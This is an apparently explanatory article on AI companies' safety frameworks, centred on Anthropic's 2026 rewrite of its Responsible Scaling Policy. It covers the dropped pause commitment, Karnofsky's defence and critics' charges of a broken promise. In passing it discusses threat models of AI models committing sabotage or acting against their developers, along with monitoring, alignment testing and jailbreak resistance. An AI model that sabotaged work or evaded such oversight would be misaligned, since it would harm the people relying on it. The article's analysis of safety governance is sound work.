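| Alibaba Cloud | 0.98 | 0.87 | D |
| xAI | 1.17 | 0.65 | D |
| DeepSeek | 1.02 | 0.47 | D- |
| Mistral | not listed | 0.33 | D- |

The small changes in the top grades probably mean little, because the Future of Life Institute added a reviewer and two indicators, on safety incidents and military work, between the two editions. It also acknowledged that it could not easily distinguish a company with poor practices from one that disclosed little, and that it had to assume official reports were true. A good grade therefore partly reflects how much a company discloses.

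### What had improved by 2026

Google released the model card for Gemini 3.1 Pro with the model in February 2026, instead of three weeks later. By June, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI had all published fuller frameworks, as legal deadlines in the US and Europe approached. Google DeepMind had extended its framework to cover manipulation, misaligned models and its internal use of models. Anthropic had committed to outside reviews of its new Risk Reports.

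Meta, which improved most on the index, had run more internal and external tests. It had also promised to publish a description of how each of its most advanced models is meant to behave, with test results showing how closely the model follows it. Meta had not yet published one when the institute collected its evidence.

Outside checks were still weak. The institute's reviewers found that almost no company had a genuinely independent review of its safety tests, and some companies paid the outsiders who tested their models. OpenAI disclosed that outside testing "was only completed after some period of broad internal use". None of the companies had run a controlled trial on the flagship model under review to see whether it helped people do dangerous things.

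Mistral and Z.ai, both original Seoul signatories, had not published a framework by June 2026, sixteen months after the deadline. Alibaba and DeepSeek had not published one either, but they had never signed.

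## Why did Anthropic drop its commitment to pause in February 2026?

On 24 February 2026 Anthropic released the third version of its RSP, which dropped the commitment to pause if its safeguards were not ready. Anthropic had amended the policy several times before, but this was a complete rewrite. It said that if careful developers stopped and careless ones did not, the careless ones would set the pace. Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, published a long defence of it the same day, in which he also argued that the old commitments had begun to harm Anthropic's own safety work.

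### What Anthropic now promises

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) lists two sets of safeguards for each threshold. Anthropic plans to put one set in place whatever its competitors do, and recommends the other, usually stricter set to the whole industry.

| What the models can do | Anthropic's own plan | Its recommendation to the industry |
|---|---|---|
| Significantly help people with basic technical training to make known chemical or biological weapons | Keep its ASL-3 safeguards or improve on them | Make a strong argument that individuals and small teams will not become significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe |
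| Significantly help expert-backed teams to make new weapons, potentially far deadlier than COVID-19 | Extend ASL-3 safeguards to more uses, and advise policymakers on detecting such threats | Make the same argument for well-funded attackers, probably with security near RAND's SL4 |
| Commit sabotage, in a place that relies on them heavily, that makes a later catastrophe much more likely | Report on the models' abilities, behaviour and monitoring | Make a strong argument that the models will not do this |
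| Automate or dramatically speed up the work of large, top-tier research teams | Pursue ambitious security research, log all critical AI development work, and test the models' alignment systematically | Make a strong argument that covers attacks by leading states, the company's own staff up to the chief executive, and the models themselves |

SL4 would protect a model's weights from state-level thieves. Under the previous version of the policy, Anthropic itself needed at least this level of security for a model that dramatically sped up AI progress. Anthropic weakened its promises about future models, the ones that most worried its critics, but Williams and Freund point out that it did not lower any safeguard it already had.

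Anthropic also dropped radiological and nuclear weapons from its policy, and no longer mentioned hacking, which it had previously kept under assessment. It did not explain these omissions. Williams and Freund guessed that it no longer thought these risks likely to lead to a catastrophe. If so, its judgement about hacking soon looked wrong, because about six months later an OpenAI model's hacking ability passed that company's highest threshold.

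In return, Anthropic promised to publish a Risk Report every three to six months. Each report covers all of Anthropic's public models and any internal ones that pose significantly more risk, including any that carry out large-scale research by themselves. Anthropic must state how large the remaining risk is and why the benefits justify it, even if competitors' models are so dangerous that its own add little risk. If the risk from the whole industry is high and Anthropic relies heavily on the comparison with competitors to justify going ahead, its board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must both approve the report.

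The Frontier Safety Roadmap is a public list of goals for security, alignment, safeguards and policy. Anthropic promised to grade its own progress openly and to try not to lower goals merely because it could not meet them. But it described the goals as public targets rather than hard commitments.

### The old and new clauses on competitors

The old escape clause was a footnote to clause 7.1.7, on policy changes, in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025). It let Anthropic lower its own requirements if a careless competitor had passed a threshold or was about to. Anthropic would then have to acknowledge the overall danger, including from its own systems, and invest significantly in persuading the US government to regulate.

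The third version has an appendix on competitors instead. Anthropic promises to delay development and deployment in two situations. Both involve a "highly capable" model, meaning one that could do what the last row of the table describes.

- Anthropic has such a model, or is about to, and has clear evidence that no competitor will have one soon. It must then delay until it can make a strong argument that it has contained the catastrophic risk, or until it no longer has a significant lead.
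- Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or close to one, can make that argument. It must then delay until its own safeguards are at least as good as theirs.

Anthropic also promises to make a significant effort to copy any much better safeguard a competitor introduces, if Anthropic could match the cost, but it will not necessarily delay anything to do so.

This leaves out the situation that worries most people, in which Anthropic and two competitors are all within a few months of a highly capable model and one of the competitors is careless. Anthropic would have no duty to delay, because it is not clearly ahead and its competitors are not all careful. It would also have no duty to delay if it could not tell how careful they are. According to Williams and Freund, Anthropic used to start from strict safeguards and lower them if its competitors were lax, whereas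 it now starts from weaker ones and raises them if its competitors raise theirs or if it has a clear lead.

Karnofsky wrote that the appendix signalled Anthropic's intentions and was not an attempt to solve the coordination problem. A company knows little about its competitors' safeguards or the models they use internally. If Anthropic had promised to pause unless it could show that its competitors were careful, it might have had to pause at great expense even when nobody thought pausing was a good idea.

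### Four amendments in four months

Readers soon asked whether Anthropic could still choose to pause. On 2 April Anthropic clarified that it could pause whenever it thought this appropriate, and added to the appendix that it "would strongly consider pausing" in other cases too. Anthropic thereby stated its intentions but took on no new duty, since any company is free to pause.

At the end of April Anthropic gave the Trust the power to request outside reviews of Risk Reports and to approve the reviewers. Before that, a review was required only if a report covered a highly capable model and Anthropic had removed information that an outside researcher would need to judge the risk. In May Anthropic redefined the threshold for new biological and chemical weapons. A model now reaches it if a well-funded team could use the model instead of having to recruit one of the few hundred or so leading specialists.

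Anthropic had more trouble with the threshold for automated research, which it revised in April and again in July. In February it had kept its old test, which was whether two years of AI progress happened in one. Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), the threshold is reached if either Anthropic's models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at a cost within a factor of five, or the overall pace of AI progress doubles and automation plausibly explains much of the increase.

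Anthropic would not count the second condition as met if AI dramatically sped up its research but something else, such as a chip shortage, kept overall progress steady. It reasoned that the trend would then probably continue instead of accelerating. That makes sense for a threshold meant to detect the start of runaway self-improvement. But Anthropic's duties to delay also depend on this threshold, so it could hand over a great deal of its research to AI before those duties applied.

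### Karnofsky and his three goals

Karnofsky began advising Anthropic on its policy about a year after the first version, joined the company full-time in January 2025, and started pushing for the rewrite the next month. His wife, Daniela Amodei, is Anthropic's president, and her brother Dario is its chief executive. One commenter under his post was astonished that people had debated the change at such length without mentioning how much money Anthropic's leaders and their families stood to make. His financial interest does not make his arguments wrong, but several of them rest on what he saw inside the company, which outsiders cannot check.

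He described three goals he had in 2023. He wanted companies to work urgently on safeguards because they would be embarrassed to miss a standard they had publicly associated with safety. He wanted to try out practices that governments could later require. He also wanted people to agree more about what the dangers were and how to reduce them. He did not think any of this depended on ironclad commitments.

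He denied that a substantial voluntary pause had ever been a main goal, though he thought a few companies far ahead of the rest might slow down somewhat. He had not expected people to treat RSPs as hard unilateral commitments that would be very difficult to revise. He wrote that he would have pushed for a much less ambitious first version if he had seen this coming.

### What the old policy achieved

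Karnofsky's best example of success was resistance to jailbreaks, the tricks people use to get forbidden answers out of a model. ASL-3 required strong resistance on chemical and biological weapons, and he believed Anthropic would not have achieved it without something very much like the RSP. Anthropic's researchers developed Constitutional Classifiers, separate AI systems that screen conversations for dangerous content, largely because of this requirement.

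Inventing the classifiers was only part of the work. Other teams had to build them into Anthropic's products, keep them cheap, and deal with customers whose harmless questions the classifiers blocked. Someone had to decide which customers deserved exemptions, and the partners who offer Claude on their own platforms had to run the same protections. Many of the people involved were busy and had their own opinions about what was dangerous. Because of the RSP, they all knew the company's leaders wanted the work done.

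Anthropic then wrote a public report on its ASL-3 safeguards. Karnofsky saw colleagues hesitate to weaken a safeguard because they would have to explain the change in the next update. He was still unsure whether jailbreak resistance for this narrow set of topics had been worth so much effort.

He thought the effect on security was mixed. Anthropic expanded its security staff and tools and worked hard to limit how fast data can leave its systems, which makes it difficult to steal files as large as a model's weights. But he worried that focusing on the weights had distracted the company from many small, dull improvements that would protect it against a wider range of attacks.

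Staff also disagreed about what ASL-3 security meant. Some thought Anthropic had to stop even skilled employees with authorised access from stealing the weights, which he considered unrealistic in the time available. Others thought the standard didn't cover such employees, and he believed Anthropic probably met that easier version even without the data limits. Anthropic settled the matter in May 2025 with a much-criticised amendment that excluded these employees from the standard.

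### The trouble with ASL-4

Anthropic had never defined ASL-4 in detail, but its staff generally understood that the standard would require protecting model weights from state-backed thieves, and perhaps making models resist jailbreaks by states too. Anthropic's leaders thought their models had a reasonable chance of crossing the relevant thresholds within two years. Karnofsky saw no plausible way to meet the standard by then without either pausing, possibly for years, or prioritizing security so heavily that the effect would be similar.

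Karnofsky cited RAND's judgement that SL5, its highest security level, was not currently possible. This only partly supports him, because the old policy required protection roughly equal to SL4, though Anthropic had warned that it might need more for automated research. In May 2025, the policy still included the statement that Anthropic believed its required safeguards were achievable "with sufficient investment and advance planning". By then, Karnofsky had been pushing to replace the policy for three months.

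In his account, the distant target did not make people work harder. ASL-3 had given them urgency and focus, but ASL-4 was daunting and abstract. They could try long shots that would probably waste a lot of money, or improve security gradually and hope the requirement would not apply soon.

The target also affected how Anthropic judged its models. Declaring that a model had crossed one of these thresholds would require the company to pause or slow down, which could damage it enormously and, in his view, do the public little good. He felt great pressure to conclude that the models lacked the relevant abilities or that the safeguards were on track. He did not think this had led Anthropic to make any unreasonable decisions, but he wished the pressure were not there.

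This is probably his strongest argument, partly because it is awkward for an Anthropic employee to make. Two weeks earlier, Anthropic had written that confidently ruling out that a model had crossed its threshold for automating a junior researcher's job required more subjective assessments than it would like. If the evidence was already this ambiguous when no pause was at stake, a threat to the whole business could plausibly affect the next decision.

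### Better targets

Karnofsky concluded from these cases that a company should choose targets that are ambitious, achievable and robustly beneficial (they will still seem worthwhile if circumstances change). Jailbreak resistance had been ambitious and proved achievable. The ASL-4 targets were far from achievable because he and others had based them on what would keep the risk low, without asking what a company could do. He compared setting targets to running a five-kilometre race, where a runner goes faster by aiming for a personal best than by aiming for the world record.

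He admitted he had gone along with the original approach. He had assumed that companies would object to anything they could not do, that some targets might be easier than they looked, and that people would eventually "figure something out" if dangerous AI arrived before regulation.

He thought Anthropic should aim for the most risk reduction per unit of harm to its business. He said he did not value the business for its own sake. But he thought that when a requirement is very burdensome and does little for safety, staff who care about safety have to spend their time on compliance, others learn to meet its wording and ignore its purpose, and a backlash against safety in general eventually follows.

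The old policy had three purposes: to describe what would make AI safe worldwide, to assess Anthropic's own risk, and to push its staff to improve. He split these into separate parts of the new policy, the industry recommendations, the Risk Reports and the Roadmap respectively. He also expected Anthropic to find it easier to be honest in a Risk Report if admitting high risk did not automatically force it to stop.

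### Why he thought a lone pause would backfire

In its 2023 plan, METR assumed that a company would know when its AI had become dangerous and could then warn others. Karnofsky now thought this assumption was mistaken. He described a "grey zone" in which a company can no longer show that the risk is low but cannot yet show anyone else that it is high. Anthropic had been in this position on biological weapons risk since May 2025, and he expected such periods to last a long time.

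He thought that if Anthropic paused in the grey zone, most people would conclude that it was deluded or raising a false alarm. Some competitors not far behind would see an opportunity, and would probably find it easier to raise money and recruit. He therefore rejected the comparison with a prisoner's dilemma, in which both sides would prefer to cooperate if they could trust each other. He also argued that a call for regulation is most credible from a leading company, because it is giving something up, while a company that has fallen behind might just want to stop the others.

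He could imagine several situations in which a unilateral pause would be right, and had written a private document about them. But those situations depended on the politics of the time and on what evidence would persuade people, and he had very little confidence that he could turn them into a rule in advance.

Under the old footnote, Anthropic could have kept its promise until a competitor's actions gave it reason to invoke the clause. Karnofsky was not sure that waiting would have been wrong. But staff would have had two incompatible plans in the meantime, and he thought Anthropic might have reason to invoke the clause soon. He expected that doing so in a political climate like the one at the time would alarm nobody, and that other companies would learn they could drop their commitments as soon as those commitments became inconvenient.

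### Kaplan's reasons

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told TIME that "it wouldn't actually help anyone for us to stop training AI models", and that unilateral commitments made little sense while AI was advancing so fast and competitors were "blazing ahead", in remarks quoted by Futurism. Dario Amodei and the board approved the new policy unanimously, according to *Anthropic Drops Flagship Safety Pledge*, Slashdot's summary of TIME's report. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* noted that Amodei and the head of Google DeepMind had both recently suggested that no AI company could slow down alone without help from regulators.

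Kaplan gave competition as the main reason for the change. Karnofsky agreed that competition was a factor but wrote that the rewrite mainly corrected design flaws. He did not think the risk from current models was high, and said that the lack of strong regulation was not new. Anthropic wrote that the situation it feared, in which it paused while careless developers went ahead, had "not yet arisen".

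Karnofsky's complaint about distorted judgement explains the timing of Anthropic's February rewrite, since the pressure began before any model had crossed the ASL-4 thresholds. Competition alone does not explain why Anthropic had to rewrite the policy, because the old footnote already let it lower its safeguards if a careless competitor overtook it. Williams and Freund add that relying on the footnote would have given Anthropic a reason to argue that its own models added little danger even when they added a lot.

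### Isn't a commitment supposed to hurt?

People make commitments because they expect to be tempted later. On this view, the pressure Karnofsky described was a sign that the old policy was beginning to work, and Anthropic dropped that policy just before keeping it would have required a sacrifice.

Karnofsky answered that a commitment only helps if the people who write it predict the future well enough. If they don't, it can force a company to do things that are bad for safety. He wanted it to be hard to change good policies for bad reasons, without making every change hard. He also pointed out that this revision had taken a year of effort, so Anthropic couldn't easily change its policy whenever it liked.

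He is right that a badly chosen commitment can do harm. But a company that has learned something and a company that has lost its nerve will give the same explanation, and outsiders usually cannot tell which is which. METR had already planned for careless competition in 2023, and Anthropic had considered it that year and refused to accept it as an excuse. The new information was mainly about how long the grey zone lasts and how hard the higher security levels are to reach.

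Anthropic could also have dealt with biased judgement by letting outsiders judge. Karnofsky favoured outside review and said that Anthropic was already arranging a review of its first Risk Report. But he did not want to make outside review compulsory until models were much more capable. He argued that an unreasonable reviewer could do a lot of damage, because Anthropic could not easily argue in public about confidential details. Independent reviewers were also hard to find, since many Anthropic employees have friends in AI safety and might become major donors to the nonprofits that could do the reviews. He conceded that the threshold for compulsory review should ideally be lower, and said it was set that high partly because Anthropic had run out of time to refine it.

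Williams and Freund suggested binding commitments that would place a fairly small burden on Anthropic, such as a minimum number of staff working on its safety goals, or board approval before it deployed models above a certain level. Karnofsky's objections to an open-ended pause apply only weakly to either.

### Who creates the political will?

Karnofsky took the political situation as given, but several people who replied to him thought Anthropic was partly responsible for it. One wanted Amodei to say publicly that a pause was possible and desirable, and accused him of making the idea less respectable in his earlier writing. Another noticed that Karnofsky had agreed that "we can't leave this up to the companies", but only in a sentence deep in a very long post. A third thought that recommending safeguards to the industry without adopting them was like preaching veganism while eating meat.

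Karnofsky replied that, in response to the change, regulators might decide that the companies' recommendations were empty talk, or they might realise that even Anthropic could not keep the risk low without regulators' help. He thought both conclusions were largely true and did not want Anthropic to keep a harmful policy to hide them. In his experience, policymakers cared a great deal about whether a safety measure would slow the industry down, so the best way to get a measure into law was for companies to adopt it first. He kept the stricter recommendations in case the politics changed. They resemble drug regulation, in which a company has to persuade an outside authority that its product is safe.

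A defender of Anthropic added that a company that wanted regulation would do exactly what Anthropic was doing: publish the risks, describe what the whole industry should do and invite outside reviewers. But Williams and Freund, who broadly accepted the argument about competition, thought Anthropic was doing less to get stronger rules than that argument implied it should. Karnofsky's point about offering a draw strengthens this criticism. If Anthropic has to stay near the front so that governments will believe it when it asks for limits, then how often and how clearly it asks matters a lot. The old footnote required Anthropic to invest significantly in persuading the US government. Now, if Anthropic uses its competitors to justify taking a high risk, it has to report what it did to encourage regulation, but it hasn't set a minimum for how much it must do.

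### What happens if Anthropic misses a goal?

Zvi Mowshowitz wrote in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that there were now "no commitments, only statements of intent". This is too strong, because Anthropic committed to keeping its ASL-3 safeguards and publishing Risk Reports. It describes the Roadmap fairly well, though, because the only automatic consequence of missing a goal is that Anthropic has to say so.

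Karnofsky thought embarrassment, annoyed executives and bad performance reviews would be enough to get most things done. He did not believe the threat of a pause had ever made people at Anthropic put safeguards above everything else. The old policy had worked mainly because everyone knew a goal was public and had the leaders' support, so anyone who endangered it met resistance. He expected the new goals to make up for weaker penalties by being more specific and realistic, but called this an open question.

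His best example is Anthropic's jailbreak protections, but the staff who developed them may have responded to the public goal, to the threat of delay, or to both. Anthropic's policy required the protections before it could release a sufficiently dangerous model, and in 2023 Amodei had told governments that missing a safety deadline would directly affect training and product launches.

Karnofsky accepted that a company with no interest in safety could adopt the same policy and publish worthless reports. He did not think any policy text could prevent that without becoming too rigid. He hoped Anthropic would publish good reports, outsiders would compare them with other companies' reports, and those companies would feel pressure to catch up.

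By 2 April Anthropic had met two of its Roadmap goals. It had launched its ambitious security research projects and finished an internal report on how changes to its data retention policies could improve its safeguards. It then replaced the goal of launching the projects with more detailed goals for carrying them out. Starting a project and writing a report are among the easier things to promise, so meeting these goals is weak evidence of what Anthropic will do when a goal threatens to delay a model.

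## Did Anthropic break a promise?

Anthropic did not violate its policy when it dropped the commitment to pause. It followed its own procedure, its board approved the change, and by the company's account none of its models had crossed a threshold that it lacked the safeguards for. Its critics complain that for more than two years the company let people believe it had bound itself to pause, benefited from that belief, and then changed the policy before it had to pause.

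### What the text allowed

The first RSP supports both sides, sometimes within one sentence. Anthropic called it a public commitment that would "evolve over time", so it was not a promise never to change anything. But Anthropic also wrote that even the first version was meant to make clear what people could expect of the company and hold it to.

Anthropic's defenders also point out that METR, Karnofsky and Anthropic had all written about escape clauses by the end of 2024. These clauses do little to justify the February 2026 change, because Anthropic's own clause depended on what a careless competitor did, and Anthropic didn't invoke it. As Zvi Mowshowitz noted in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the company is now willing to reach a threshold first. Its defenders therefore have to rely on Anthropic's general power to amend the policy.

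In 2023 Anthropic expected to use its power to change the policy mostly for incremental updates, and to loosen the policy substantially only in an extreme emergency. In the discussion of *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Karnofsky's defence of the rewrite, a LessWrong user called aysja similarly wrote that people had expected Anthropic to adjust its safeguards as it learned more, and that removing the conditional commitments altogether was "the breaking of a meaningful promise". Karnofsky replied that other projects he had worked on had changed almost beyond recognition, and that he would have expected the same of RSPs. He may well have expected that, but he did not work at Anthropic in 2023, and what Anthropic published that year is much closer to the expectation aysja described than to his.

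Anthropic also kept the old language after Karnofsky started pushing for the rewrite in February 2025. In the version that took effect on 31 March 2025, it still called the RSP a public commitment not to train or deploy dangerous models without safeguards. A company can debate a policy internally without telling everyone, and Karnofsky gave some public warning when he said in an interview before the rewrite that "we do need to get rid of some of this unilateral pause stuff". But someone who read only the policy would not have known that the pause was in doubt.

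### When may someone change a commitment?

Much of the argument depends on the difference between a commitment that can be revised for good reasons and a statement of current intentions. Suppose a man tells a friend that he plans to drive to the airport on Friday and has a spare seat. If he changes his mind, he only has to let her know. Now suppose he promises to take her. He can still cancel if his child falls ill, but not because the drive is long and petrol is expensive, since he knew that when he promised. If she turned down another lift because of his promise, he owes her an apology, and perhaps the taxi fare, even if he had a good reason to cancel.

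Anthropic's policy could have been more than a statement of intention even though the company had the right to revise it. Whether it was depends on which reasons for revising it were legitimate and on what the company owed to people who had relied on it.

By this standard, Anthropic's reasons for the change were mixed. It had learned that some tests were ambiguous and that the higher security levels were hard to reach, which can justify revising a commitment. But it had foreseen in 2023 that a pause would be expensive and that competitors might carry on in the meantime. Karnofsky's explanation, which was mostly about design flaws, is therefore a better defence than Jared Kaplan's, which was mostly about competition. Kaplan told TIME that he didn't think the company was making "any kind of U-turn".

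Drake Thomas, an Anthropic employee who defended the new policy, objected that no version of the RSP had explained what a "commitment" was, how to interpret one in a document that everybody expected to change, or what would happen if Anthropic broke one. He said the early versions had ambiguities "you could drive a truck through". His description of the text is fair, but Anthropic wrote that text and chose the word "commitment", which normally means more than "plan".

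### The Hubinger exchange

The best-known evidence that Anthropic's staff treated the RSP as a promise is a set of comments by Evan Hubinger, who had helped draft it. In October 2023, Akash Wasil complained that the RSP did not make clear when Anthropic "would actually pause". Hubinger called this patently false, quoted the commitment to pause, and called the conditions "very clear". He wrote that it was hard to take anything else Wasil said seriously and that he was "really disappointed" in what he called "exceedingly lazy takes". Another Anthropic employee, Zac Hatfield-Dodds, marked his agreement. But Hubinger acknowledged in the same comment that the existing conditions and safeguards were not enough to prevent an existential catastrophe.

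Oliver Habryka, who had taken Wasil's side in 2023, brought these comments up again after the February 2026 change. He accepted that the RSP had always allowed Anthropic to revise it. But in his experience, Anthropic's supporters had routinely dismissed or insulted people who predicted that it would.

Hubinger answered that he didn't understand what the quotation was supposed to prove. Wasil had claimed that the policy did not say when Anthropic would pause, and Hubinger maintained that it did, "right in the text". He said he had not been discussing the separate question of whether Anthropic might later change the conditions for pausing.

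Habryka replied with an analogy, in which he imagined a LessWrong user who worries that he can't tell from the site's privacy policy how likely his private messages are to reach third parties. Habryka tells him that the policy clearly commits the site never to share them, and that the user obviously hasn't read it. A week later, Habryka uses a clause that lets him change the policy, and sends the messages to strangers. When the user complains, Habryka says he was only describing the policy as it stood at the time.

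Hubinger is right about what his comment literally addressed, but Habryka's reading of the exchange is more natural. Wasil had asked when Anthropic would *actually* pause, and someone who asks that usually wants to know what the company will do. Hubinger could have said that the lines were clear but that Anthropic's leaders might move them. Mowshowitz found Habryka's reading convincing, while Thomas thought Habryka had taken the comment out of context.

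Habryka and Hubinger had also set up the 2023 prediction market on whether the security rules would make Anthropic pause. Hubinger had thought there was a reasonable chance they would. Habryka later pointed out that the market's terms made no exception for a change of policy, which suggests that neither of them expected Anthropic to simply rewrite the RSP. By April 2026 the market had fallen to about 0%. Yet Hubinger was partly right about how demanding the rules could become, since one of Karnofsky's reasons for wanting to replace them was that he thought ASL-4 would force a pause.

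### What staff said in private

Besides Hubinger's comments, Habryka cited his own conversations with Anthropic employees. He wrote that they had told him "on more than a dozen occasions" that the RSP bound the company to the mast. In almost every conversation, he said, they called it an explicit commitment and told him he should hold Anthropic to its thresholds. By his account, none of them said that it depended on other companies adopting similar policies. At most, they said Anthropic would revise the policy as it learned what worked.

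Habryka recalled employees telling him at various events that Anthropic aimed to withstand state-backed hackers and was ready to pause if it couldn't. He thought this was absurd, because attackers had held the advantage over defenders for decades and hardly any large computing project had ever kept states out. He predicted that Anthropic would change the ASL-4 standard before it had to meet it. Many people told him he must be bad at thinking about security and should defer to Jason Clinton, Anthropic's head of security. If Habryka remembers these conversations correctly, they weaken the best excuse for the change, because some people already knew the security standard would be hard to meet.

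Habryka also thought the policy had misled people outside the company. He described a common conversation in which someone said the US had to beat China to powerful AI, he answered that China would just steal the model, and the other person objected that Anthropic had committed to preventing that. Another commenter, who had spent time with people working on AI security, funding and policy, had never heard any of them mention the RSP as a reason to pursue such strong protection. Habryka replied that he meant safety researchers and leaders of effective altruism, the movement that funds much of their work, and that he didn't think security specialists had been misled.

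These are one critic's memories of private conversations, and he did not name the employees who had made the promises. Karnofsky thought there was probably some truth in such claims, but was surprised to have seen so few specifics about "who promised what" and who had made important plans because of it. He had mostly seen people quote Hubinger, and he couldn't recall hearing such promises himself, though he had been at Anthropic for only about a year. Habryka exempted Karnofsky from the complaint and called him clear and consistent.

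Karnofsky's request for specifics is reasonable, especially for claims that people chose jobs because of the RSP. There is much better evidence that Anthropic gave the general impression Habryka described. Karnofsky himself wrote that "Anthropic is responsible for that", and in 2023 Anthropic singled out the commitment to pause in its statement to the British government.

It is less clear whether the employees who spoke to Habryka believed what they said. Mowshowitz thought that if they did, Anthropic had gained enormously from their mistake, and outsiders should not treat this as an accident. Habryka would be surprised if they said they had been deceived, because some of them had drafted the policy and were so senior that he couldn't see who would have deceived them. But people can sincerely expect to keep a promise and fail to imagine how they will feel when it becomes hard to keep, so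 the policy's failure is not evidence that the employees were lying.

### Ó hÉigeartaigh's charges and Thomas's answers

Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, an AI governance researcher at Cambridge, made the case against Anthropic in a series of questions. Thomas answered them publicly, and Mowshowitz reprinted the exchange. Ó hÉigeartaigh asked when the company had decided that its commitments held only in a favourable environment, and whether it had told its staff. He wrote that the whole point of a commitment is that people can rely on it when the environment is not favourable.

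Thomas did not think there had been such a moment. There was no secret version of the RSP with extra footnotes about how binding it was. Staff had the authors' intentions, some precedents, and a sense of what a reasonable decision would look like. Early discussion of something like the third version was widely accessible inside Anthropic from January 2025, and even more staff had been able to see near-final drafts for at least three months. This answers the question better for staff than for everyone else.

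He then conceded that the tone of the company, much of the first RSP, and many employees' statements in 2023 and 2024 had presented "a much more ironclad view of these commitments" than the third version reflected. He called this "pretty poor judgement", said it deserved criticism, and included himself among the employees who had acted poorly. His account supports Habryka's, and although he was speaking for himself, he had no obvious reason to exaggerate.

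Ó hÉigeartaigh also made four more specific charges, of which he presented the last only as plausible.

- **Anthropic and its staff used the commitments to dismiss and undermine critics.** Thomas thought Hubinger's comment was a bad example but expected that this kind of thing had happened.
- **They used the commitments to recruit people who cared about safety.** Thomas agreed that the RSP had played some role, though he thought talk of not pushing the frontier of AI capabilities had mattered significantly more. He regretted any part he had played, and recalled having been fairly open that he thought a unilateral pause was relatively unlikely.
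- **They used the commitments to argue for voluntary measures when governments had more appetite for harder regulation.** Thomas disagreed. He thought the purpose, and the expected effect at the time, was to make it more likely that governments would turn such commitments into law. He asked Ó hÉigeartaigh how exaggerating their strength had made regulation less likely.
- **They used the commitments to attract investors who cared about safety.** Thomas would not comment on internal fundraising, but checked that Ó hÉigeartaigh did not mean Anthropic's first major funding round, which took place well before the RSP existed. Ó hÉigeartaigh had said he could not confirm this charge.

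Thomas also argued that precise thresholds had turned out to be very hard to specify years in advance. He called it "kind of a success story" that they had been tried out as voluntary commitments, which he thought had prevented a bad law that might have caused a backlash.

A trial that reveals a flaw is useful only if governments know it is a trial. If they thought the leading companies had already bound themselves, they had less reason to hurry. This may answer Thomas's question, but it shows only how the harm could have happened. To prove the charge, Ó hÉigeartaigh would need evidence that particular officials held back because of the RSP, and he didn't offer any in this exchange.

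Thomas still maintained that Anthropic had kept to its published policies and that people should criticise it loudly whenever it broke them. He objected to the idea that the company had committed to things "in perpetuity no matter what", though few critics claimed it had. Most critics thought the RSP should have been harder to change, and Thomas understood why people were angry about the first version's language on amendments.

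### The dispute over advancing the frontier

Some of the anger in 2026 came from an earlier dispute. Before Anthropic had an RSP, many people in AI safety believed it had promised not to advance the frontier, meaning it would not build AI systems more capable than the best existing ones. This mattered to them because a company that stays slightly behind can study dangerous models without making its competitors hurry.

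The dispute became public in March 2024, when Anthropic released Claude 3 and advertised it as better than its competitors' models. Commenters on LessWrong compared what they had heard. One had understood from a conversation with Dario Amodei in October 2022 that Anthropic would build models at or beyond the frontier for research but give customers only its second-best ones. According to others, Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook who funds AI safety work, had also understood from Amodei that Anthropic would not meaningfully advance the frontier. But one person who had been closely involved in the community since before Anthropic existed had hardly heard of such a commitment, and an Anthropic employee had never had that impression. Others doubted that Claude 3 had advanced the frontier, since it scored below one version of OpenAI's GPT-4 on some tests.

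Nobody could produce a written promise, so people argued about who had said what to whom. Ruben Bloom, who works on LessWrong, later recalled Anthropic employees telling him in 2022 that he should worry less about the company because it "commits to not push the frontier". In his account, after Anthropic abandoned that idea, the RSP became its main argument that it was safe, and then "that too has caved".

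In February 2026 the philosopher Robert Long asked whether the case about the RSP was like the one about the frontier. He suggested that in both, Anthropic's official position did not strictly entail the promise, but the company had given a strong impression that it had made one and benefited. Habryka thought the RSP case was much stronger, because the evidence about the frontier was largely private and ambiguous, whereas "in this case we have great receipts".

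The first dispute makes the second worse for Anthropic, because at least some staff offered the written RSP as the answer to doubts about the company's unwritten promises. When Habryka asked employees about the frontier, they told him that the RSP, unlike any vague earlier assurance, was a real commitment. The Anthropic employee in the 2024 discussion wrote that the old strategy had been "amorphous", but that the company would now "scale and deploy only within the confines of the RSP". One commenter warned that year that the RSP could cause the same kind of dispute, because readers would expect a pause and Anthropic would reply that it had never said exactly which safeguards it needed.

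The RSP did have a great advantage over the talk about the frontier, because Anthropic had written it down. People could see when the company changed it, and Anthropic had to explain why.

### What if the change was right?

The Twitter user 1a3orn noticed that critics of the new policy mostly talked about duties and broken promises, while its defenders talked about consequences. Habryka thought both sides were right. He thought the old RSP was "obviously unworkable" given what Anthropic was trying to do, so the company should never have published it and was right to abandon it. But he also thought Anthropic had broken a promise, and that people should hold it accountable for that.

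Habryka wanted Anthropic to stop scaling and campaign for a pause, but not *because of the RSP*. He thought stopping for that reason would make it look as though the company had accidentally promised something foolish, taken itself out of the race, and now wanted to hold everyone else back. Long thought that Hubinger, who had called RSPs commitments, should either have fought the change or accepted the description "we decided to break our commitment".

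Mowshowitz agreed that hardly anyone wanted Anthropic to keep its old promises purely because it had made them. He also credited Anthropic for announcing the change in advance, which he considered more honest than quietly rewriting the policy just before a release. In the airport example, this is like the man cancelling on Wednesday, which gives his friend time to look for another lift.

Critics held Anthropic accountable mostly by trusting its commitments less. Sam Bowman, an Anthropic researcher, said the new policy was an attempt to work out which "firm commitments" had the most leverage. Habryka answered that a commitment isn't firm if the company is "just playing around with different commitments". When Thomas wrote that Anthropic was now "committed" to reporting on the risks of some internal models, Habryka asked people at Anthropic not to start using that word again so soon, and suggested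 "intending" instead. He said that if Anthropic failed to publish such a report, he could hardly accuse it of breaking a commitment, because staff would point him to Karnofsky's post. Thomas offered "committed to under this policy", which Mowshowitz also rejected.

Thomas had his own complaint about the critics. He felt "something like mourning or grief" for the spirit of the first RSP, but he thought the third was better and wanted people to examine it. He could immediately think of three significant problems with it, and expected nobody on Twitter to mention any of them. Mowshowitz sympathised, but replied that a policy is much harder to criticise productively when its statements are not commitments.

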